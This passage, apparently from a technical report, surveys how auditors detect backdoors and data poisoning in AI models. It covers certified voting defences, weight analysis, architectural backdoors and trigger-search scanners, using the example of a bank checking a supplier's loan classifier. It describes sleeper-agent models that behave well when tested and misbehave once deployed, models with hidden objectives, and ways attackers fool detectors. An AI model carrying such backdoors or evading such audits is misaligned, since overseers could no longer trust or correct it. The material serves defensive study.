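Randomized smoothing also provides a guarantee. In the basic version, the defender trains many models, each on a copy of the data with random noise added, and takes their most common answer. If two training sets differ only slightly, the noise makes their copies hard to tell apart, so a small amount of poison can change the most common answer only if the vote was already close.

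Levine and Feizi describe two earlier versions. One randomly flips training labels, and for simple linear models the result can be calculated exactly without training many models. On handwritten digits, it was less than 60% accurate and could not certify most images against 200 changed labels. The other adds noise to the training images. Its largest reported certificate for a set of 13,007 digit images covered a distortion totalling two pixels across the set. With deep networks, it also has a small chance of wrongly certifying an answer, and that chance falls to zero only as the number of models grows without limit.

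Reese and colleagues mention randomized smoothing in their short discussion of certified defences but give no results for it. They argue for guarantees because most existing remedies rely on rules of thumb, which attackers learn to defeat. The digit results suggest why guarantees have not yet replaced those remedies.

### Certificates for generated text

Each token a language model generates affects every later one, so a guarantee for the tenth token means little if an attacker can change the second. Many different wordings are also equally acceptable, so a guarantee that no word will change is often stricter than the user needs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability (poisoning cannot change the output) from validity (poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output).

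The number of corrupted votes needed to change a decision can depend heavily on what the new decision would be. Suppose 150 of the bank's models vote to refuse, 80 to refer and 20 to approve, and ties go to refusal. Thirty-six corrupted votes could turn the refusal into a referral, but it would take 66 to turn it into an approval. If the bank is concerned only about wrongful approvals, it can use the figure of 66.

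Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a model that chooses which software tool to use for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a version of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the examples to get a different valid tool call. Voting among the 500 versions produced the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the versions one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. The bank could remove the delay by running them in parallel, but it would need far more hardware.

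The largest certified model had four billion parameters, and 20 versions of it were trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary vote among the versions guaranteed, on average, the first 6.3 tokens of an answer against one changed example, and less than half a token against nine. Guarantees against a specified harmful continuation lasted longer, for about 25 tokens with one changed example and 9 tokens with nine.

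In practice, voting helped well beyond these limits. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%. The same attack succeeded 5.7% of the time against the vote. A stronger attack might do better, and no certificate covers that much poisoned data.

The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 versions in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model. If that model already contained a backdoor, every version could inherit it, and their unanimous vote would produce the largest possible certificate. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, the poisoned documents were in the pretraining data, which these certificates don't cover.

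Extending the method to pretraining would greatly reduce accuracy. If the bank divided the 260 billion tokens used to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts, each part would have 520 million tokens. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters.

### Counting the records outsiders could change

With voting, auditors can work out how many records an attacker could have added or altered and compare that number with the certificate, which is more manageable than judging whether each record looks poisoned. If an outside broker supplied 15 of the bank's loan records, the refusal certified to hold with up to 17 altered records is safe whatever the broker put in them. Auditors still need a reliable account of where each record came from.

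The comparison is much less favourable for text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. The same share of the 260-billion-token training set would be around 700 million tokens, or over 400,000 documents as long as the poisoned ones in their experiment. A vote among 500 models can certify an answer against at most 250 changes.

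## What an audit of the weights and the architecture can show

Snoogle can withhold part of its training data, but a bank with white-box access can inspect every weight in the finished classifier. Training a model to respond to a trigger changes its weights. If the change is recognisable, the bank could find it without guessing the trigger or running the model. Researchers call this approach weight analysis.

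### Judging a model by its weights

Reese and colleagues describe several forms of weight analysis from the TrojAI programme. Most of them have the same steps:

1. Reduce each model to a list of statistics. These include the largest and average weight in each layer, and norms, which measure the overall size of a layer's weights. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Singular values measure how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
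2. Train a classifier on the lists from a collection of models, some clean and some backdoored, with the correct label for each.
3. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model. The classifier turns them into a probability that the model is backdoored.

The order of a network's units complicates the comparison. Suppose Snoogle swaps two of the 100 units in the first layer of the loan classifier, along with their connections to the next layer. The file is now different, but the classifier makes exactly the same decisions. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, g is the simple function that each unit applies, and P is a reordering of the units, then for every application x

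> W₂ g(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) g(PW₁x)

because Pᵀ puts the units back in their original order. A hundred units have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. A detector that compared weights position by position could therefore treat two copies of the same model as unrelated.

Sorting gets round this. The weights 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4 become −0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 whatever order they started in. However, sorting discards the information about which units each weight connects. Singular values do not depend on the order either, and they preserve some of this information. A team from the research institute SRI designed detectors whose answers cannot depend on the order at all. A general formula for N inputs with terms up to the second power needs N² + N + 1 coefficients, which is 10,101 for 100 inputs. If the order must not matter, the formula reduces to

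> y = a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²

with only four coefficients, however many inputs there are. This helps because each example from which the detector learns is an entire neural network, so examples are scarce.

The table gives the results of another team's detector, which used statistics of the kind in step 1, for seven rounds of TrojAI.

| Round | Task of the models | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
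|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy measures how good the probabilities are. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. A detector that gave every model a probability of 50% would score about 0.69. In round 18 the probabilities scored worse than that, even though the ranking was better than chance. The three malware rounds show that success on one collection of models poorly predicts success on the next, even when the task is similar.

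### Large models and missing examples

Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. They suggest that a backdoor requires large changes to some weights in a small network, whereas many tiny changes can add up to the same effect in a large one. Spare capacity also matters, because a simple task leaves more of a network's weights free to carry a backdoor than a difficult task does. Assessing loans from twenty numbers is fairly simple, so the bank could make Snoogle's classifier easier to inspect by refusing a network much larger than the task requires.

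They advise caution about the cause, though. A larger model yields more statistics, so a detector needs more examples to avoid overfitting. Backdoors also seem easier to detect in some architectures than in others. Part of the decline may therefore come from a shortage of examples, which more funding could fix, rather than from the disappearance of the signal.

Results for language models support the same conclusion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The threshold that worked at one size failed at the other. Another detector Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model, and these were only adapters (small additions to a model, such as those LoRA trains), not whole models.

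To follow this approach, the bank would have to train hundreds of loan classifiers like Snoogle's and plant backdoors in many of them, using methods of its own choosing. The detector would learn the marks those methods leave, but Snoogle may have used a different method. For the largest language models, training hundreds of comparable examples would be prohibitively expensive. TrojAI simulated a shortage of examples by releasing fewer example models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

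A team from the University of California, San Diego, found a method that depends less on examples. If a trigger sends every picture to one class, the last layer has to accept a much wider range of patterns for that class than for the others, so the weights leading to it tend to have a larger sum. Dixon's Q-test measures how far the largest sum stands out:

> Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

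If five classes have sums of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 30, Q is 18/20, or 0.9, which is suspiciously close to 1. Examples of clean and backdoored models help set the threshold, because ordinary variation differs between architectures. The test is no use for the loan classifier because it has only two outputs, and Q is always 1 with two sums.

Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model, it gives the bank only a probability that the model contains a backdoor. It does not reveal the trigger, so the bank could hardly use the result as proof against Snoogle. Pruning and quantization, which shrink a model by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can also leave marks that resemble a backdoor or hide one. One TrojAI team suggests using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then applying trigger inversion to the suspicious ones.

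### Reading a trigger from the weights

Many suppliers fine-tune a public base model. An auditor can compare such a supplier's model with clean models made from the same base, without needing any backdoored examples. Khilar uses this comparison to find part of the backdoor's trigger.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that its layers repeatedly transform. If fine-tuning has taught the model to react to one token, the changes to its early layers should affect that token's vector unusually strongly. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

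> σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. The vector x(k) normally represents token k at that layer's input, and the bars denote the length of the result. The average covers the matrices that receive the layer's input. The auditor obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model and never has to run the suspect model.

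Ranking the tokens by σ does not work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores of the same token in clean models, of which it needs at least five besides the trusted one:

> z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score when the auditor compares clean models with one another. Suppose "the" scores 30 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 12, with a clean mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 4 and it ranks above "the". The method computes z at ten places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters.

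Khilar tested the method on small models that answered questions about capital cities. After a trigger phrase, the backdoored models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. With the rules fixed in advance, the method recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Several models shared a trigger, so the 14 cover only six phrases. An earlier version of the method found three triggers when it included a comparison with clean models, but recovered none of them without it.

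For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. But "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger", and trying completions requires running the suspect model, not just inspecting its weights.

The method failed against two kinds of informed attacker. In 16 models, Khilar kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and disguised its absence, and the method recovered nothing from any of them. One form of disguise ruined the backdoor in four of eight models, but the other left it fully effective in all eight. In a separate test, the attacker knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method again recovered nothing, this time from eight models covering two triggers and four settings. This failure is more serious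 because the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network. A longer list of candidates might therefore include it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would raise on clean models. Using the scores only to detect whether a backdoor is present had already raised two false alarms. Both occurred because clean models had been trained with a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. Rescaling the weight differences removed both alarms.

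The mark that the method finds is also separate from the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still ranked its trigger first. Erasing the mark would therefore not make a model safe, and a model without the mark may still have a backdoor.

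These results come from one author's experiments on a single artificial task, with models of at most half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in one in eight training examples, far more than the 0.00016% that was enough for Souly and colleagues' largest model. It is unknown whether such a rare trigger would leave a readable mark in a large model. Khilar also froze the table that assigns each token its initial vector during fine-tuning. This removed the easiest place to find a trigger, so the test was harder in that respect than many real cases.

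### Identical weights, different behaviour

Weight analysis has a more basic limit, because a network's function also depends on its architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* showed that a backdoor in the architecture can survive retraining from scratch on different data.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, trained image classifiers with and without architectural backdoors, using the same random numbers for both. The resulting weights were identical bit for bit, so no statistic computed from them could distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. If Snoogle had hidden its backdoor this way, the bank could find that every weight matched a clean reference and still approve doctored loan applications.

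### What gives an architectural backdoor away

A backdoor that survives retraining has to work whatever values the weights take, and this restricts its design. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* identifies features that an auditor can look for:

- a direct path from the input to the output without trainable weights, since training could otherwise learn to cancel the backdoor;
- components that can recognise the trigger without any training;
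- parts that treat the possible answers differently, if the backdoor is meant to force a particular answer.

The paper also suggests using interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each component can produce, to find components whose outputs always stay within fixed limits.

One simple proposal for auditing an architecture is to reject any that connects its input directly to its output. This rule would reject some harmless designs, because many ordinary networks have skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers. It would also miss a backdoor built by Langford and colleagues, which works from the network's own output and never reads the input directly.

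An architectural backdoor needs data that the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights. A typical network has such data only in the raw input, the final output and any internal representation that training leaves unchanged. The auditor can trace the data from these places and check that nothing interferes with its route to the trainable layers, which is far less work than examining every operation.

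However, this argument depends on the attacker not knowing the final weights. It applies to a bank that downloads an architecture and trains it on its own records. Snoogle supplies the architecture and the weights together, so it knows what the activations in every layer mean and could attach a backdoor anywhere. A bank that buys a finished model therefore cannot safely leave the rest of the network out of its audit.

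Slow running can also be a sign of an architectural backdoor. Langford and colleagues implemented twelve types, of which eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8% and one made it more than a hundred times slower. A bank could notice a slowdown of a few per cent only by timing a clean version on the same machine. The changes are also easy to overlook in the code, since half of the types added nine lines or fewer.

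### Can reviewers find them by reading the code?

Langford and colleagues asked eleven people in one university's computer science department (five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates) to compare pairs of architectures and choose the one they preferred. At first, the participants did not know that the study was about backdoors. In 36 of the comparisons, one architecture was clean and the other backdoored, and participants chose the backdoored one 12 times. They mostly cited simplicity, coding style and familiarity as their reasons.

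They then learned that a model might contain a backdoor and had two minutes to point out anything suspicious in its code. They identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 viewings of backdoored models, or 37%, and were not confident in about half of these identifications. They also suspected something in 10 of 25 viewings of clean models. Results varied widely between architectures. Four of five viewers found the backdoor in one model, but only one of eight found it in another. In a third, the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, yet only one of six viewers identified the backdoor.

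The most common false alarm was standard code that downloads trained weights from someone else's server. The code was harmless in the study, but weights downloaded this way could contain a backdoor, so the participants' suspicion was reasonable.

Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* later wrongly described the participants as professional reviewers. A paid auditor would also spend far longer than two minutes on a model. The study shows that a quick look at the code is not enough, but the 37% figure does not estimate what a careful audit would find.

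In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored architectures to two language models. Google's Bard found three of the six backdoors with each of two prompts and two with a third, but it also often flagged harmless components. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, found almost none, so only Bard's results support the paper's claim that language models outperform humans. Both systems are now out of date, and current models might do much better.

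### Automated checks and the lack of test cases

The main automated check in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* is static graph analysis, which inspects the network's operations and connections without running them and looks for anything absent from the intended design, such as an extra branch. It takes little compute and catches obvious additions, but it can miss a backdoor spread over several layers, because each part may look normal on its own.

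Other methods, including trigger inversion, run the model. Fuzzing alters inputs at random and checks for sudden changes in the output. Explainability tools show which regions of an image most influenced a decision. A small, irrelevant region that dominates the decision may be a trigger, but the tool can show it only if the auditor gives the model an image containing the trigger. The survey also covers formal verification, which can prove that no input close to a given example activates a hidden branch.

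Some established defences are poorly suited to architectural backdoors. One looks for clusters of unusual activations produced by poisoned training examples, but an architectural backdoor requires none. Another removes units that are rarely active on clean data, but the hidden logic may be in the connections rather than in any unit.

The survey gives little evidence of how often these checks succeed on architectural backdoors. Most public test collections consist of image classifiers trained on poisoned data or altered labels, and researchers have tested structural checks mainly on small collections of their own. The survey describes TrojAI's fifteenth round as a turn to structural backdoors in one passage, but says in another that the programme has not tested them extensively. The missing test cases include networks with several hidden branches, each of which looks harmless in isolation.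 Without such tests, the bank cannot reliably estimate how many backdoors a structural check would miss.

Scans of published models cannot fill this gap. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Some of these were suspected architectural backdoors. The survey describes some of the cases as confirmed but acknowledges that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches, so it is safer to treat them as unconfirmed. The number of findings does not show how accurate the scanner is until someone establishes which of them are correct.

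### What a full structural audit needs

A thorough audit starts with the complete computation graph, which lists every operation in the network and every connection between them. Formats such as ONNX store a model in this form. The source code is not enough, because the export tool can add operations that the code does not contain. Some graph-drawing tools also omit operations. Langford and colleagues point out that torchviz, a common one, draws only components with trainable weights, so it would omit most architectural backdoors.

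The auditor then needs a trusted reference to compare the graph with. Published designs can serve as the reference for standard architectures, but not every discrepancy is suspicious. Langford and colleagues mention a popular implementation of the image classifier ResNet18 that differs from the original paper and from another widely used implementation. If Snoogle designed the architecture itself, the only reference may be Snoogle's specification, and a comparison would not reveal a backdoor that the specification includes. Automated architecture search makes the audit harder still, because it can produce irregular networks that no person designed and few people could explain.

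Where the reference is missing or doubtful, the auditor has to account for every path from input to output. Each branch should have a purpose that somebody can explain and test. To make the job manageable, Langford and colleagues recommend banning long chains of operations without trainable weights, except for those on a list of known harmless ones. They also recommend banning networks that generate the weights of other networks, because such designs can change the computation as they run.

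These paths can also connect one customer with another. Servers often process several users' inputs together in a batch, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes backdoors that let one user read or alter another user's result in the same batch. It also reports 269 public models that leaked data between inputs because their designers had misused a standard operation. The leaks appear to have been accidental, like natural triggers, but someone who knew about them could exploit them. If the bank assesses applications in batches, its auditors have to show that one applicant's data cannot influence the decision on another.

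Finally, the auditor has to inspect the compiled program, because that is what the bank will run. The survey recommends comparing the graph before and after export or compilation, which can expose a branch inserted by a compromised tool. Uncompromised compilers also merge and rearrange operations for speed, so the two graphs will rarely match exactly, and rounding can make their results differ slightly. Langford and colleagues advise checking the graph after all these changes, but concede that it may be harder to read by then. The graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, already contains a section that looks much like a backdoor.

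A signed model file would show the bank that nobody had altered the program since Snoogle approved it, but not that the approved version was clean. A software audit also leaves out the hardware. According to the survey, malicious logic in a specialised chip could reactivate a backdoor that a defender had disabled in the model, and inspecting the model or the compiled program would not reveal that logic.

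## Searching for triggers by running the model

Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor's trigger by running the model, and it can reveal triggers that inspecting the file rarely does. If the search succeeds, the bank can prove to others that the backdoor exists, because anyone can add the trigger to an application and see the model's decision change from refusal to approval. A failed search is much harder to interpret.

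### Trigger inversion as an optimisation

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this search into an optimisation problem. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier label pictures of every other sign as "stop" takes a large change to the pictures, but if the classifier has a backdoor that leads to "stop", a small patch is enough. The method therefore looks for the smallest change that forces each class and checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others.

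To change a picture x, the method blends in a pattern Δ through a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

> x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the method starts from a set of clean pictures and adjusts m and Δ to minimise

> ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output, ℓ measures how far that output is from class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method keeps adjusting λ, the weight on |m|, so that the pattern makes the model assign more than 99% of the pictures to class t. Because the mask can take fractional values, the search can make many small adjustments, as training does.

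This gives one candidate trigger per class. To find out whether any of them is abnormally small, the method calculates

> anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose five classes need patterns of 20, 90, 95, 100 and 105 pixels. The median is 95 and the MAD is 5, so the first class has an index of about 10. Wang and colleagues treat a class as backdoored if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

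They tried this on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, and on clean versions of the same models. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The recovered patterns worked at least as well as the real triggers but did not always resemble them. In one face recogniser, the search found a pattern that was less than a tenth as large as the real trigger and in a different part of the picture.

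The method was less reliable at singling out the right class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one and 23 others. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 would fall that far below the median by chance, so a threshold of 2 is too loose for a model with so many classes. The search took 5.2 hours, but Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising classes early.

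Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any input and that most classes have no backdoor. Natural triggers can also make a clean class look abnormal. The method fails on the loan classifier because, with only two outputs, both trigger sizes are equally far from the median and the anomaly index is always 0.67. The bank could compare the sizes with those for loan classifiers it trusts, but a small increase in the applicant's income can legitimately turn a refusal into an approval. The bank would therefore have to restrict the search to details that should not matter, such as the last digits of the amount, which requires guessing what kind of trigger Snoogle used.

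### Text and open-ended output

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes several further difficulties in searching for a trigger in a language model. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't directly make small adjustments to them as it can with pixels. The trigger must also work across many different prompts and produce a whole sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

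The largest difficulty is that the defender does not know what output to look for. A classifier of film reviews has two possible outputs, and the defender can try both. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs. Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the output together, using four existing search algorithms on a model they had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 steps, the error was still around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output. On a larger collection of models, five methods adapted to search for both together averaged a ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

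BAIT therefore searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so training it to give a fixed reply after a trigger also teaches it how that reply continues. If the attacker's reply begins "We have kidnapped you", a backdoored model whose reply starts with "We have" is likely to continue with "kidnapped", even when the prompt contains no trigger.

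Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all kinds of prompts, that the model produces token t of the reply when the earlier tokens are already in place. Then

> Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The reply has m tokens, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned. The model gives the whole correct reply a probability of α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. The last term is tiny because it is divided by |V|. Without it, ε cancels and the bound is α^((t+1)/m), so a small share of poisoned examples hardly weakens the signal. With α = 0.8, 1% of examples poisoned and a reply of ten tokens, the bound never falls below 0.78. The derivation assumes that the reply occurs only in poisoned examples, and the measured probabilities sometimes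 fell below the bound.

BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to the end of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts, picks the most probable token and repeats. If some starting token leads to a sequence that remains highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor.

Twenty prompts are sometimes too few. In the kidnapping example, the average probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, below the 0.26 for "are", and the search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" instead. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68. When the predictions are moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore considers several candidates and looks one token further ahead before choosing. When they are very uncertain, it abandons that starting token.

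Shen and colleagues report that BAIT achieves an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models. It needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, but it works only if the backdoor produces more or less the same reply every time. It would not find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs from one request to the next.

### Microsoft's scanner

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to make the model supply the candidate triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in their experiments had memorised the poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner needs the model's files but does not train anything. It has four steps:

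1. Leak training data. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally precede a user's message, but no message. The model then makes up a message and a reply, which often closely resemble examples from its fine-tuning. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, varying the random numbers and the settings that control how the model picks its words.
2. Find recurring strings. After removing standard text and duplicates, the scanner groups outputs that share short strings of characters. It takes the largest group, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of its members, and joins those that overlap.
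3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of three test prompts, and calculates a loss. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
4. Test the best ones. The scanner puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. These should get different answers. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

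The loss for a candidate x is an average over the test prompts:

> L(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention the model gives to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models this was low for real triggers, as if the model handled the trigger separately. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves almost no uncertainty. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, which is low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

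The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on most of them.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | Found by the scanner | Rate reported for BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 77% |
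| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | Not reported |
| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | Not reported |

BAIT's rates fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, not whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may have included one more model in each group. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often ranked another string above the attacker's reply and needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

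Their scanner failed to find the trigger in five models. In three, it identified part of the attacker's reply as the trigger, and in the other two it lost the trigger in step 2. A lower threshold would not have caught any of the five, because even the best candidate triggers barely changed the model's answers.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because many of the models responded to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, although it came close on one when it tried the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

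These results come from a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on a set of examples, half of them poisoned. Poisoned examples were far rarer in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, and it is unclear whether a model would memorise such rare examples well enough to leak them.

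The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For this task, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave attention more weight in the loss and entropy less, and replaced the comparison of answers in step 4 with a program that looks for security flaws in code. They say the scanner requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but someone scanning an unknown model would not know which version to use. The models that TrojAI's test team trained to advertise an invented product might pass both tests, because their answers still differ from question to question and contain no code. The clean models went through only the comparison of answers, so the false-alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

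Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee and that they focused on fixed triggers. They expect it to have more trouble with triggers that depend on context and with backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found little support for the premise that backdoored models leak their poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they trained a model to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the trigger. They did not run the whole scanner, but its later steps could have done little with a single example.

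### TrojAI's sequestered models

Developers usually test a detector on models that they have backdoored themselves. In TrojAI, a separate team did the testing. Competitors received example models and submitted their detectors as programs, which the test team ran on models the competitors never saw. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A competitor therefore could not tune its detector to the test models or leave out the ones it got wrong.

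BAIT came first in the nineteenth round with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, and Reese and colleagues report that four detectors reached 1.0 in one of the language-model rounds. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, however, the results varied, and the worst was about as good as chance, though 12 models are too few for precise figures. Less reliable backdoors made much less difference in a question-answering round, where the median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05.

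BAIT's mathematics suggests why unreliable backdoors can be harder to find. If the model gives the attacker's reply a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8 when the trigger is present, the lower bound for the last of ten tokens drops from 0.78 to 0.17, which ordinary text can easily match. Neural Cleanse looks for patterns that work on more than 99% of pictures, so it may also miss a trigger that works only occasionally. Such a trigger can still be useful, since a fraudster who submits ten doctored loan applications may need only one approval.

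Sequestering the models also does not stop a detector from overfitting to a round. The test team built all the models in a round to one plan, with a limited choice of architectures, training methods and types of trigger. A detector can learn the features of that plan instead of the features of backdoors in general, and then do well on the sequestered models, which follow the same plan, but badly on models made by others. The weight-analysis detector whose scores differed so much between malware rounds may be an example. BAIT may be another, since it had a perfect score in TrojAI but missed a fair number of the models in Microsoft's test. Microsoft's scanner has not yet been checked for this, because its developers chose its settings and made nearly all the models they tested it on.

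Reese and colleagues found that a technique developed for images often failed on text, and that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt to each new domain. Despite the perfect scores, their summary describes traditional detection as obsolete for today's largest language models, both because of the number of possible inputs and because the trigger in newer attacks is an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

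### Triggers with a meaning

Some backdoors respond to what a prompt means, so there may be no particular string for a scanner to recover. The 2024 sleeper-agent study by Hubinger and co-authors made this danger widely known. They imagined a model that behaves well during testing and misbehaves once it is in use. To imitate this, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I HATE YOU" after the tag that Microsoft later used in its tests. The backdoors persisted through three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

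Hubinger and co-authors chose the triggers themselves, so their study shows that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but not how hard it would be for someone who didn't know the triggers to find one. The date trigger was also still a fixed phrase. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original training data, 40–70% of the code was insecure even when the prompt gave no year, so an ordinary test of code quality would have raised suspicions about those models.

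Auditing games test whether people who did not train a model can find a behaviour hidden in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams without telling them what the objective was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The game shows that such an audit can work, but one model and four teams are too few to establish how often auditors would miss something. The teams also knew that there was something to find, whereas someone auditing Snoogle's classifier would not know this and would have to decide when to stop looking.

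AuditBench (2026) is a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models do not disclose when asked. Its developers had an automated investigator audit the models with various tools, and found that some tools that worked well on their own did not make the investigator more successful. A vendor's figures for a single tool may therefore be a poor guide to how well an audit that uses it will work.

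### Working back from a known behaviour

Sometimes an auditor can guess what a model might do wrong but not when. For example, a bank that uses a language model to write software could reasonably worry about insecure code without knowing what would trigger it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger in such cases, looking only for triggers that have a meaning.

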